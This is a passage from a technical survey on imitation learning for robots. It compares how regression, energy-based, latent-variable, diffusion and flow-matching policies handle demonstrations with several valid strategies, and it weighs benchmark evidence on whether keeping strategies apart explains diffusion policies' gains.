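The proof does not guarantee that a trained network will keep every valid action, which matters when experts differ. If a network approximates this energy with a small error, its chosen pair still lies close to some correct pair, but even a tiny error can raise the energy of one valid action above another's and remove it from the answers. An uneven split in the data has the same effect. At the obstacle, where 60% of the drivers go left and 40% go right, an energy that fits them perfectly is about 0.41 lower on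 the left, since $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. A thorough search for the minimum therefore goes left every time, even though the network has learned both strategies. To produce both, the policy would have to sample actions in proportion to $e^{-E}$.

On a real robot arm, Florence and colleagues compared the method with squared error in 60 trials of each task:

| Task | Lowest energy | Squared error |
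|---|---|---|
| Push the red block to its target, then the green | 85.0% | 35.0% |
| Push both blocks, in either order, to either target | 88.3% | 55.0% |
| Insert a block with 1 mm of clearance | 83.3% | 6.7% |
| Sort eight blocks by colour | 48.3% | 19.6% |

Keeping strategies apart is probably not the main reason for these large gains. The advantage was smaller when demonstrators could choose the order and targets than when the order was fixed, although the free-choice task also had about four times as many demonstrations. It was largest for the insertion task, where the robot must nudge the block and stop abruptly. In a simulated test with only one correct action in each situation but a sudden switch between two goals, the method reached 95% success with up to 16 controls, while training with squared error did so only with up to 8. Florence and colleagues emphasise such abrupt changes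 as well as multimodality.

### Why negative samples make training unstable

Lowering the energy of recorded actions is not enough, because a network could do that by giving every action a low energy. Turning energies into probabilities requires dividing $e^{-E(s,a)}$ by its total over all possible actions, which is usually impossible to calculate. Florence and colleagues therefore compare each recorded action with a set of other actions $\tilde{a}_1, \dots, \tilde{a}_N$, called *negative samples*:

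$$L = -\log \frac{e^{-E(s,a)}}{e^{-E(s,a)} + \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-E(s,\tilde{a}_j)}}.$$

The loss falls when the recorded action has lower energy than the negatives, which are randomly sampled actions. Near the obstacle, training therefore raises the energy of steering straight ahead and lowers the energy of the recorded steering values, −1 and +1.

The simplest method draws negatives uniformly from the whole range of actions, typically 256 for each record. With one control, about 26 fall in any given tenth of the range, but with six controls, only one in a million falls within a given tenth of every control's range. Almost all the negatives are then obviously wrong, and the network can reject them without learning to tell a good action from a nearly good one. *Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies* (Singh, Tu and Sindhwani, 2023) shows that the training signal then nearly vanishes and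 learning stalls. In tests by Florence and colleagues, the uniform method failed beyond five controls.

They dealt with this by using the network's own energies to move the negatives towards actions it currently favours. This makes the negatives harder, but Singh and colleagues prove that the network then learns the ratio of the experts' distribution to that of the negatives, rather than the experts' distribution itself. Suppose 80% of the negatives fall on the left of the obstacle and 20% on the right, scattered as the drivers' actions are. The ratio is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 on the left and 0.4/0.2 = 2 on the right, so the lowest energy is now on the minority's side. If the negatives match the drivers exactly, the ratio is 1 on both sides and the energies are equal.

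The negatives also change whenever the network does. Ta, Cousineau and colleagues (2022) found in *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* that the formula for moving the negatives also added the wrong amount of noise. Correcting it made the samples more accurate but did not improve the policies, and the incorrect version often worked best with almost no noise. They tentatively suggest that the loss rewards making actions depend strongly on the situation, and that negatives very close to the recorded actions help with this.

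*Diffusion Policy* (2023) reports that implicit behavioural cloning was unstable to train. The training loss fell smoothly, but the error on the training actions spiked and the success rate in simulation fluctuated, which made it hard to choose which saved version of the network to use. Shafiullah and colleagues had to stop training early on two of their tasks to prevent overfitting, which may partly explain the method's poor scores there. The method was also slow, taking 52 milliseconds to choose an action in the kitchen task, compared with 2.8 for the Behavior Transformer.

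To repair this, Singh and colleagues train a second, simpler model to propose negatives. In the loss, they subtract the logarithm of each action's probability under that model from the action's score, $-E(s,a)$. This removes the bias whatever the proposals are, and good proposals keep the training signal from fading. Policies trained this way matched or beat diffusion policies at planning paths around obstacles and pushing blocks. The instability therefore comes from the original training method, not from scoring actions.

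### Long sequences of actions

All of these policies can represent several strategies for a single decision, but planning many actions together is harder because the alternatives multiply. A road with ten obstacles that drivers pass on either side has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ routes. A mixture density network that outputs whole routes needs one component per route, and a Behavior Transformer that clusters whole routes needs one bin per route. With fewer, different routes share a component or bin and are averaged together.

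An energy network has to search among the routes, though it doesn't need a list of them. Planning sixteen steps at once with two controls means searching for a single action made of 32 numbers. With 32 controls and 2,000 demonstrations, even the improved search used by Florence and colleagues succeeded only some of the time. Choosing one step at a time keeps the search small, but the policy may then switch routes partway.

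## Policies that turn random noise into actions

A policy that takes random numbers as an extra input and converts them into an action doesn't need a list of routes or a search among them. At the obstacle, the policy draws one number $u$ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It steers left if $u$ is below 0.25 and right otherwise, so it goes left 60% of the time. With ten obstacles, ten such numbers are enough to produce any of the 1,024 possible routes.

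The conversion is hard to learn because the recordings contain steering angles but no values of $u$. If a program paired each recording with a random $u$ and trained the network with squared error, $u$ would be unrelated to the recorded action, and the best output would be −0.2 for every $u$. During training, the network therefore gets an input that depends on the recorded action. In a latent-variable policy, this input is a short code that a second network computes from the action. In diffusion and flow matching, it is a noisy copy of the action. When the robot runs, pure noise replaces this input.

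### Latent-variable policies

The usual latent-variable policy is a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three parts. The *encoder* works only during training. It reads the situation $s$ and the recorded action $a$, and outputs a Gaussian distribution $q(z \mid s, a)$ over a code $z$, the latent variable. The *decoder* $f(s, z)$ turns the situation and a code into an action. The *prior* $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian, supplies the codes when the robot runs and there is no recorded action to encode. Training minimises

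$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\, d(a, f(s,z)) \,\big] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid s,a) \,\|\, p(z)\big),$$

where $d$ is the reconstruction error, such as squared or absolute error. The second term keeps the encoder's codes close to the prior, and the weight $\beta$ sets how strongly. Without it, the encoder could put the left-hand drivers' codes near −50 and the right-hand drivers' near +50. The decoder would then have no practice with the values near 0 that the prior supplies.

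The same term raises the loss as the code carries more information. At the obstacle, a code that always identifies the side carries 0.67 nats (one bit is 0.69 nats), so it adds at least $0.67\beta$ to the loss, but it removes the squared error of 0.96 that remains when the decoder ignores the code. Identifying the side therefore lowers the total loss only if $\beta$ is below about 1.4. Above that, a policy that ignores its code and steers into the obstacle has a lower loss.

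### ACT and its unused code

In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained the best-known policy of this kind, Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), on a pair of robot arms costing less than $20,000. A person demonstrates each task by moving two smaller arms, which the larger ones follow. ACT takes four camera images and the joint positions and predicts a short sequence of future actions together, called an *action chunk*. Its encoder receives the demonstrated chunk and the joint positions but not the images, which speeds up training. After 50 demonstrations of each task, ACT inserted a battery in 96% of 25 trials and opened a small cup in 84%. After 100 demonstrations of threading a cable tie, it succeeded in only 20%.

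ACT's demonstrations all came from one person, but they still varied, for example in where one gripper handed a piece of tape to the other. The code $z$ was meant to capture this variation. But when the robot runs, ACT sets $z$ to 0, the centre of the prior, so the same situation always produces the same chunk of actions. ACT therefore cannot alternate between two strategies, even if its codes distinguish them perfectly.

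Zhao and colleagues nevertheless found that removing the encoder lowered average success on two simulated tasks with human demonstrations from 35.3% to 2%. With scripted demonstrations, removing it made almost no difference.

*The Latent That Never Was* (Kang, 2026) repeated the comparison with the original code and did not reproduce the large drop. In a first run, on images altered by video compression, the policy without an encoder did better, by 45.2% to 26.0%. With the original images and ten pairs of training runs, the encoder's advantage was 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −7.0 to 13.6), so the encoder could still modestly help or hurt performance. Changing either the length of training or the choice of saved network could reverse the ranking, but Kang could not explain the original 2%.

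The original training command sets $\beta$ to 10, so each nat of KL divergence adds 10 to the loss, while the entire reconstruction error is about 0.09. At that setting, Kang found that none of the 32 numbers in the code varied appreciably with the demonstration, and that replacing the code with zeros barely changed the reconstruction error.

In a further test, a coin flip decided whether a script handed a cube over high or low. The demonstrated chunk given to the encoder showed the height, but the images given to the decoder did not at first. The code still helped little when $\beta$ was 0.001 or more. With $\beta$ at 0.00001, it cut the early reconstruction error by 76% to 83%, but the policies completed the task less often than policies with no encoder. This is probably because the decoder had come to rely on the code, which ACT replaces with zeros when the robot runs.

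### How much information a penalty leaves

Datres and colleagues prove how far the penalty can go before a latent-variable policy loses its strategies. Suppose a situation has $K$ strategies, and let $M$ be the one in a given recording. The encoder reads the recording, and the decoder produces some other strategy, or none at all, with probability $\rho$. The code must then carry at least

$$B_\rho = H(M) - H_b(\rho) - \rho \log(K-1)$$

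nats. Here $H(M)$ is the uncertainty about the strategy before anyone sees the action, which is $\log K$ if all are equally common, and $H_b(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$ is the allowance for errors. To distinguish two equally common strategies perfectly, the code needs 0.69 nats. If one error in ten is acceptable, it needs 0.37.

The loss sets a ceiling on this information. Let $C$ be the loss of a policy that ignores its code, which pays no penalty. The best policy has a loss of at most $C$, and since its reconstruction error cannot be negative, its penalty is also at most $C$. The average KL divergence is therefore at most $C/\beta$. It is also at least as large as the information that the code carries about the action, $I(A;Z \mid S)$, so, averaging over situations,

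$$B_\rho \;\le\; I(A;Z \mid S) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL} \;\le\; \frac{C}{\beta}.$$

If $C/\beta$ is smaller than $B_\rho$, the policy with the lowest loss cannot distinguish the strategies that reliably. In ACT, $C$ is 0.09 and $\beta$ is 10, which allows an average of at most 0.009 nats. Datres and colleagues predicted from their analysis that ACT's default would probably produce a policy with a single mode. They did not train ACT, but Kang's measurements agree with their prediction.

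A small enough $\beta$ does not guarantee that the policy will learn to use the code. ACT's ceiling is about 90 nats at $\beta = 0.001$, but Kang measured only about 0.002 nats on the original human demonstrations.

Datres and colleagues tested the ceiling on simulated navigation tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each. The policy sees one image of the starting position, the obstacles and the goals, and outputs the entire 60-step path, with no chance to correct it later. The task called Circle has two routes, and Sequential has two choices in a row, making four routes. If the code is to identify the route at least 90% of the time, the theorem rules out any $\beta$ above 1.25 on Circle and 0.365 on Sequential. Performance failed well before those limits:

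| Task | Success at increasing values of $\beta$ |
|---|---|
| Circle | 77% at 0.001, 97% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1, 17% at 0.31, 0% at 0.62 |
| Sequential | 92% at 0.001, 94% at 0.01, 73% at 0.02, 0% at 0.04 |

On Sequential, the policy lost its strategies when $\beta$ was about a ninth of the theoretical limit, so a value just below the limit is not guaranteed to preserve them. The lower score on Circle at $\beta = 0.001$ shows that the penalty can also be too weak. The codes at that setting identified the route every time, but the prior probably supplied some codes unlike any the decoder was trained on.

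A different penalty doesn't penalise codes for carrying information. It compares the overall distribution of codes across many recordings with the prior, without constraining each code separately. Left-hand codes can then fill one half of the prior and right-hand codes the other. Datres and colleagues tried two measures of the difference between the distributions, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and Sinkhorn divergence. Across four navigation tasks, the MMD version produced valid paths 72% of the time with codes from its encoder, but only 57% of the time with codes from the prior. With the ordinary penalty, the figures were 65% and 61%. The looser penalty keeps more information about the strategy, but the decoder can use fewer of the codes drawn from the prior.

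### Diffusion policies

*Diffusion Policy* adapted a method from image generation to robots. It has no encoder, and training repeats three steps:

1. Take a recorded observation $O$ and the action chunk $A^0$ that followed it.
2. Choose a step number $k$ at random and add Gaussian noise $\varepsilon^k$ to the chunk, with more noise for higher $k$.
3. Show the network the observation, the noisy chunk and $k$, and train it to predict the noise.

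The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

$$L = \big\|\varepsilon^k - \varepsilon_\theta(O,\, A^0 + \varepsilon^k,\, k)\big\|^2.$$

To act, the policy starts from pure noise $A^K$ and repeatedly removes part of the noise that the network predicts:

$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\big(A^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\big).$$

The numbers $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ vary with $k$ according to a fixed schedule. The policy's randomness comes from the initial noise and the fresh noise that each pass adds, and both can affect which strategy the policy ends up with. The network processes the camera images only once per chunk, however many passes follow. The real robots used a faster version that needs 10 passes instead of 100 and takes about a tenth of a second.

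Training a policy to predict noise avoids the negative samples that made implicit behavioural cloning unstable. The predicted noise corresponds to the slope of the energy, which describes how changing an action makes it more or less probable. The total used to convert energies into probabilities is the same for every action in a given situation, so it does not affect the slope.

In 2023, *Diffusion Policy* reported an average relative improvement of 46.9% over the best earlier methods on 15 tasks, some simulated and some on real robots. In simulated block pushing, for example, success at placing both blocks rose from 71% with the Behavior Transformer to 94%, a relative improvement of 32%. The 94% came from a diffusion policy with a transformer network. With a convolutional network, the success rate was only 11%.

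The diffusion policy succeeded in 95% of trials on a task where a real robot had to push a T-shaped block onto a target and then move clear. A recurrent network with a mixture density output succeeded in 20%, and implicit behavioural cloning in 0%.

In one simulated example, the robot started where it could go round the block on either side. The diffusion policy chose left and right about equally often, while the mixture density and energy policies favoured one side. This gives some evidence of how many strategies each policy kept, which success rates do not measure.

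### Why squared error does not ruin diffusion

Diffusion policies train with squared error, the same loss that makes a regression policy steer into the obstacle. The network averages only over the clean actions that could have produced the noisy action it receives. When there is a lot of noise, either strategy could have produced that action, so the average lies between them. Once little noise remains, usually only one strategy could have produced it, so the network averages only that strategy's actions.

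A case with one control shows this exactly. Suppose the recorded actions are −1 and +1, equally often, and the network sees $x = a + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has standard deviation $s$. Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean action, since each is $x$ minus the other. The odds that $x$ came from +1 instead of −1 are

$$\frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2s^2}}{e^{-(x+1)^2/2s^2}} = e^{2x/s^2}.$$

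Weighting +1 and −1 by these odds gives the best guess under squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}[a \mid x] = \frac{e^{2x/s^2} - 1}{e^{2x/s^2} + 1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{x}{s^2}\right).$$

For a noisy action at $x = 0.5$, the guess changes from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as the noise falls:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Best guess of the clean action |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | more than 0.999 |

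The denoising loop uses this by moving only part of the way towards each guess. In the version without fresh noise, halving $s$ moves the action halfway to the guess. Starting at 0.5 with $s = 1$, the guess is 0.46 and the action moves to 0.48. At $s = 0.5$ the guess is 0.96 and the action moves to 0.72. At $s = 0.25$ the guess is almost exactly 1, and removing the remaining noise takes the action there. A start at −0.5 leads to −1 in the same way. If the policy had jumped to its first guess, it would have steered to 0.46 and hit the obstacle, which blocks everything between −0.5 and 0.5.

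With the drivers' actual 60/40 split, the best guess becomes $\tanh(x/s^2 - 0.20)$. As the noise grows without limit, this approaches −0.2, which is the regression policy's output, so a regression policy is in effect a diffusion policy that stops at its first and least precise guess.

*Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (2023) studies the same two equally likely points. At high noise, denoising draws every sample towards a single resting point in the middle. Below a critical noise level, that point becomes unstable and two others replace it, one for each answer. Which answer a sample reaches depends almost entirely on random fluctuations near the critical level. In the example above, the resting points are the solutions of $x = \tanh(x/s^2)$. There is one when $s \geq 1$, and there are two stable ones when $s < 1$. *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion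 models* (2023) derives an equation of the same form and notes that it also describes how a simple model of a magnet acquires a direction as it cools.

The resting point divides smoothly in two only when the two answers are balanced, according to *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (2025). With a 60/40 split, the left-hand resting point moves gradually from −0.2 towards −1, while the right-hand one appears abruptly at about 0.57 when $s$ falls to about 0.82.

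### Flow matching

Flow matching replaces the gradual removal of noise with a velocity that carries each sample from noise to an action. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, traces the name to work by Lipman and colleagues and notes that it includes the path used by standard diffusion as a special case. The simplest version draws a noise value $u$, takes a recorded action $a$ and places a point on the straight line between them:

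$$x_t = (1-t)\,u + t\,a, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

A sample that moves along this line at constant speed has velocity $a - u$. The network learns to predict that velocity from the point, the time and the situation, again with squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t, t, s) - (a - u)\big\|^2.$$

To act, the policy draws fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ in small steps.

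Many lines pass through the same point, some on their way to −1 and others to +1, and the best prediction is the average of their velocities. For two equally common actions at −1 and +1, the average is

$$v(x,t) = \frac{\tanh\!\big(xt/(1-t)^2\big) - x}{1-t}.$$

At $t = 0$ the velocity is $-x$, so every sample starts moving towards 0, midway between the strategies. Later the $\tanh$ term grows, and the samples turn towards −1 or +1. A policy that covered the whole distance in one step would follow the initial velocity to 0 and hit the obstacle.

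The averaging therefore bends the paths, which *Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026) attributes to conflicting directions in the training pairs. The exact average velocity still carries the noise distribution precisely onto the target distribution (*Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, 2026), so a 60/40 split in the data would remain 60/40, assuming a perfect network and very small steps. The paths tend to be straighter than those of diffusion, so the policy can take fewer steps (*StocBench*, 2026). Datres and colleagues used 10 steps for flow matching and 100 for diffusion.

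### The limits of a smooth map

A trained diffusion or flow-matching policy that adds no noise after the initial sample is a map $G$ from that initial noise to an action. Datres and colleagues show that the smoothness of $G$ limits how well it can separate strategies. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the greatest factor by which $G$ stretches the distance between two noise values.

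At the obstacle, safe actions to the left lie below −0.5 and safe actions to the right lie above 0.5, leaving a gap of width 1. A map that stretches distances by at most $L$ must cross that gap over a range of noise values at least $1/L$ wide, and every value in this range leads to a crash. For an even split between left and right, the range lies in the middle of the Gaussian, where values are most common. At least 38% of samples then crash with $L = 1$, 4% with $L = 10$ and 0.4% with $L = 100$.

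The general theorem counts the strategies $N$ that each receive more than a chosen probability $\tau$. If the strategies are at least $\Delta$ apart, then

$$N \le 1 + \left\lfloor \frac{2\big(\sqrt{2\pi}\,|\Phi^{-1}(\tau)| + 1\big)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\tau} \cdot \frac{L}{\Delta} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$ is the point below which a standard Gaussian has probability $\tau$. The limit does not depend on the number of controls or the length of the chunk. It is, however, very generous. At $\tau = 1\%$ the factor in front of $L/\Delta$ is about 545, and no more than 99 strategies can each have over 1% of the probability anyway. The theorem therefore rules nothing out unless $L/\Delta$ is below about 0.18, and the lowest value that Datres and colleagues measured was 1.67.

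A second result is more useful in practice. Let $W$ be the probability that the policy produces an action belonging to no strategy. With $\varphi$ for the density of the standard Gaussian,

$$L \cdot W \ge (N-1)\,\frac{\Delta}{2}\,\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big).$$

For a given number of strategies, halving how much the network can stretch the noise doubles the minimum share of wasted samples. Each extra strategy also raises that minimum. Keeping a network's output smooth, as engineers do to stabilise training, can therefore make a policy more likely to lose strategies or produce actions between them.

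### Navigation with up to sixteen routes

Datres and colleagues compared the policies on Circle, Sequential and two harder navigation tasks. In Corridor, sixteen passages lead to the same endpoint, and in Radial, sixteen goals surround the starting point. A path counted as a success if it hit no obstacle, ended close to a valid endpoint and was not suspiciously short. One policy combines two of the methods above by using flow matching to generate a latent code, which a decoder turns into a path.

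| Policy | Circle (2 routes) | Sequential (4) | Corridor (16) | Radial (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Latent code, ordinary penalty | 96% | 94% | 47% | 48% |
| Diffusion | 100% | 89% | 41% | 44% |
| Flow matching | 94% | 91% | 44% | 49% |
| Latent code from flow matching | 100% | 96% | 48% | 46% |

Regression averaged the routes on every task and never succeeded. All the generative policies in the table managed nearly every route at least once, even when there were sixteen, but more than half of their paths failed on the two hardest tasks. Keeping all the strategies was therefore not enough to make a policy reliable.

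Another latent policy, which chose its codes from a learned list, did best on Corridor and Radial, with 52% on each. But its training was erratic, and in some runs it failed completely on Sequential.

To test whether smoothness played a role, Datres and colleagues took pairs of noise values that led a flow-matching policy to different routes and tracked the output as they gradually changed one value into the other. On Circle and Sequential, the path switched abruptly, with estimated stretch factors of 7.9 and 17.7 relative to the distance between routes, and almost none of the intermediate outputs were invalid. On Radial and Corridor, the factors were 2.6 and 1.7, and about half of the intermediate outputs were invalid. This fits the theory, but the smoother maps also had to cover four to eight times as many routes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothness.

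### A surgical robot with two safe places to grasp

The same researchers then used a physical surgical robot, which had to grasp a piece of bowel tissue in a model abdomen without touching a sensitive area. The robot could grasp safely on either side of that area. They recorded 45 demonstrations for each side and ran every policy 20 times. The latent policies in this test used a prior that depended on the situation. The split between the sides in the table follows from the entropy that Datres and colleagues report for each policy.

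| Policy | Successes out of 20 | Grasps in the sensitive area | Split between the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 | 20 | went between them |
| Flow matching | 19 | 1 | 50/50 |
| Latent code, ordinary penalty | 17 | 2 | 70/30 |
| Latent code, overall penalty (Sinkhorn) | 17 | 2 | 100/0 |
| Latent code from flow matching | 16 | 0 | 78/22 |
| Latent code, overall penalty (MMD) | 13 | 3 | 58/42 |

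Regression made the dangerous error in every run, even though no demonstrator had made it. Each policy had only 20 runs, so the difference between 19 successes and 16 could easily be chance, but the gap between those policies and regression is too large to be chance.

The Sinkhorn policy stopped using one side entirely during training, yet it succeeded as often as the policy with the ordinary penalty, which used both sides. To complete this task, a policy had to avoid averaging the two strategies, but it didn't need to use both.

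## Do diffusion policies succeed because they keep strategies apart?

Diffusion and flow-matching policies often beat regression policies on robot benchmarks. The usual explanation is that they keep incompatible strategies apart, while regression averages them. This explains the crashes at the obstacle and the surgical robot's failures, but whether it explains the benchmark results is less clear, because the policies being compared often used different networks, as in the tests of the Behavior Transformer.

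### The same networks with and without noise

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) removed this difference. They compared flow matching with regression on 28 benchmarks, and turned each flow network into a regression policy by fixing its noise and time inputs at zero. Most of the benchmarks contain a single task, and on these they tested three modern network designs with about 20 million parameters each. They also fine-tuned π0, a pretrained robot model, on the 130 tasks of the LIBERO benchmark.

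Flow matching did better by more than 5% on only a few tasks. The table shows the success rate of the best network for each method on four simulated tasks, where the policies received exact positions instead of images.

| Task | Flow matching | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T (push a T-shaped block onto a target) | 98% | 95% |
| Kitchen (all four chores) | 100% | 98% |
| Transport (long, coordinated movements) | 88% | 68% |
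| Tool-Hang (precise insertion) | 86% | 68% |

Researchers usually cite Push-T and Kitchen as multimodal, since the robot can go round the block on either side in Push-T and do the chores in different orders in Kitchen. But the large gaps are on tasks that demand precision or coordination. The choice of network also mattered a great deal, with regression's success on Tool-Hang ranging from 40% to 68% across the three designs.

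### Looking for separate strategies in trained policies

Pan and colleagues then checked whether the flow policies had learned separate strategies. They chose moments when several actions seemed reasonable, such as the start of the Kitchen task or a position on the T-shaped block's axis of symmetry, and sampled many actions at each. The samples formed a single cluster every time. On Push-T, all the sampled paths went round the same side of the block, whereas the example in *Diffusion Policy* used both sides about equally. Whether a policy keeps both routes on Push-T may depend on details of training or on the exact starting position.

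In a more direct test, the robot executed the mean of 64 sampled actions instead of a single sample. Averaging would cause a crash in the example of the obstacle in the road, but it made little difference on the benchmarks. Success fell from 97% to 95% on Push-T, from 99% to 97% in the Kitchen and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang. The test would not detect strategies that can safely be averaged, such as two chores that begin with similar reaching movements, but it should have detected strategies that can't be, and the usual explanation depends on those.

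Pan and colleagues also removed disagreement from the data. They ran a trained flow policy with its noise fixed at zero, kept the successful runs and used them as new demonstrations, so that each observation led to only one action. Flow matching still beat regression, by 72% to 64%, compared with 78% to 58% on the original human demonstrations.

The gap therefore shrank from 20 points to 8, more than the "slight narrowing" Pan and colleagues describe. They accept that the human data may contain some hidden multimodality. But the new demonstrations also lacked human hesitation and came from a network much like the ones being trained, so the 12-point drop cannot all be attributed to strategies, and the remaining 8 points need another explanation.

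In another experiment, the researchers added disagreement instead of removing it. They made the demonstrating policy pause occasionally, so that in similar situations it sometimes waited and sometimes moved. If flow matching wins by handling such conflicts, its lead should have grown. Its lead was 17 points on the deterministic data and 13 points with pauses, and it stayed at 13 when they also added random noise. These figures are averages over the three designs on Tool-Hang, using smaller networks and the best checkpoints.

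### A policy that corrects its own first guess

Pan and colleagues instead attribute flow matching's advantage to a combination of two features. One is *supervised iterative computation*, in which the network refines its output over several steps and training provides a target for each step. The other is the noise that training adds to the network's inputs.

They tested this with a minimal iterative policy, which has both features but does not learn a distribution. For a recorded situation $s$ and action $a$, with Gaussian noise $z$, it minimises the average of

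$$L = \|\pi(s, 0, 0) - a\|^2 + \|\pi(s,\, 0.9a + 0.1z,\, 0.9) - a\|^2.$$

The last input indicates which step the network is performing. In the first step, the network predicts the action from the situation alone. In the second, it also receives a slightly noisy copy of the recorded action and predicts the clean one. When the robot runs, the network predicts an action, multiplies it by 0.9 and feeds it back for correction. This process is not random, so the same situation always produces the same action.

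This policy roughly matched flow matching across the benchmarks with two passes through the network instead of nine. On the hardest group of LIBERO tasks, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow matching and 78.0% for squared-error regression. Removing either feature hurt it on Tool-Hang:

| Version of the policy | Success on Tool-Hang |
|---|---|
| Two steps, with noise in training | 80% |
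| Two steps, no noise | 54% |
| Two steps with noise, but no target for the first step | 42% |
| One step, with noise | 54% |

The obstacle example shows that this policy does little to preserve strategies. With the 60/40 split between left and right, the best first guess is −0.2, so the second step receives −0.18. In training, that step saw inputs clustered around −0.9 and +0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. An input of −0.18 is far more likely to have come from the left-hand cluster, so the ideal correction is −1 and the car passes safely on the left. But the input is about seven standard deviations from the nearest cluster, where a real network would have had almost no training data. With an even split, both steps output 0 and the car crashes. The policy cannot alternate between routes in either case. The policy's good results are therefore strong evidence that these benchmarks seldom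 require a policy to represent several strategies.

It is still unclear why the correction helps. Flow matching did not predict held-out demonstrations more accurately than regression. With one network on Tool-Hang, its squared error was higher (0.080 against 0.063), yet it succeeded 76% of the time against regression's 20%. When Pan and colleagues pushed the robot slightly away from the demonstrated states, flow matching and the two-step policy produced actions closer to combinations of what experts had done nearby than regression did. They call this *manifold adherence* and say that no known mechanism explains why it should be stronger in these policies than in regression.

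### Counting strategies in the recordings

A trained policy may lose strategies that were in its data, so examining the policy cannot show for certain what the demonstrators did. Datres and colleagues examined the recordings instead. For each of 1,000 sampled moments in a robot dataset, they found similar states in other demonstrations and fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the states and the actions that followed. They then counted the peaks in the distribution of actions for the chosen state, ignoring any with less than 2.5% of the probability. On their navigation tasks with 2, 4 and 16 known routes, they counted an average of 2.00, 4.00 and about 15.9 peaks.

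| Dataset | Average count, next 10 actions | Average count, next 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| BlockPush (two blocks, two targets) | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Surgical grasping | 1.47 | 2.27 |

In the five simulated datasets, the average number of strategies available at each moment is close to one, but an average can hide a few important moments. On BlockPush, the robot can choose which block to push first only until it starts towards one of them. If 14% of moments offered two strategies and the rest offered one, the average would be 1.14, and those moments could still decide whether a run succeeds.

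The policies' performance makes that less likely for BlockPush, where regression placed an average of 1.99 of the two blocks and flow matching placed 1.61 at its best checkpoint. Flow matching did better on Push-T, where the method found almost no alternatives. Its final overlap between block and target was 0.83, against 0.72 for regression. If keeping strategies apart gave flow matching an advantage, the pattern would have been the opposite.

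### How sparse data can hide a choice

Demonstrators can disagree without the data containing two different actions for the same situation. In the Kitchen dataset, each state consists of 30 numbers. Splitting each number's range in half gives more than a billion cells, far more than a few hundred demonstrations can cover. Recordings of two people who start with different chores will seldom fall in the same cell, so a network can link each choice to some small, irrelevant difference in the scene.

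This seems to be what happened in the Kitchen. Across 1,000 runs from varied starts, Pan and colleagues found that regression completed the chores in about as many different orders as flow matching did. Datres and colleagues found more variety in the completed sequences with regression (3.43 bits) than with flow matching (3.08 bits). The policies also reacted sharply to small changes. When Pan and colleagues nudged the robot's action slightly, the next action changed by up to 14 times as much on average with regression, and by up to 12 times as much with flow matching. On Push-T, both figures were below one.

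The same sparsity limits the count of strategies in the recordings. When Datres and colleagues accepted only very similar states as neighbours, the Kitchen count fell to 1.00, probably because few recordings were close enough to compare. Larger datasets may contain more direct conflicts, which would give generative policies an advantage that these benchmarks do not show. Pan and colleagues leave open how much multimodality appears when one policy learns many tasks, as do Datres and colleagues for large collections of real robot data.

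### Tasks designed around a choice

The methods do perform differently when researchers build a choice into the task. In *MARS Policy*, Jia, An and colleagues (2026) created three such tasks: choosing among four passages to reach a goal, pushing a cube left or right with a gripper, and slowing down or accelerating to cross an intersection safely. Their deterministic baseline generates each action from the robot's recent movements instead of random noise. On the navigation task, it sometimes settled on one passage and reached the goal, but it often got stuck near an obstacle. On the other two tasks, its success was erratic and it often failed completely.

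Standard flow matching used all four passages fairly evenly, in 20, 24, 29 and 24 of 100 runs. Adding an absolute-error penalty on the final predicted action changed the counts to 10, 36, 40 and 4, so the policy almost stopped using one of the outer passages. On the physical robots, flow matching also drifted towards one strategy when demonstrations were few or training went on too long.

The paper's own policy adds noise only where it expects a choice. It generates actions from the starting point

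$$a_0 = (1-w)\,a_{\text{recent}} + w\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise and a small network sets a weight $w$ for each control. A penalty in training pushes $w$ up when demonstrations with similar recent movements go on to differ. On four tasks with physical robots, *MARS Policy* reports a 16.67% improvement in average success over flow matching, and the time to choose an action fell from about 28 milliseconds to 5. At least two of the four tasks had only ten trials per policy, so the improvement in success is less certain than the improvement in speed.

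Keeping strategies apart also lets an operator choose between them. Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, prove that an ideal flow policy maps a separate region of the initial noise to each strategy, and that each region's probability equals that strategy's share of the data. In practice the regions blur into one another, and a rare strategy may disappear. Their method gives each labelled strategy its own distribution of initial noise, so the operator can select a strategy by sampling from its distribution. After training on data with a 10/90 split, the policy followed requests for the rare strategy more than 90% of the time.

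### Measuring which strategies a policy uses

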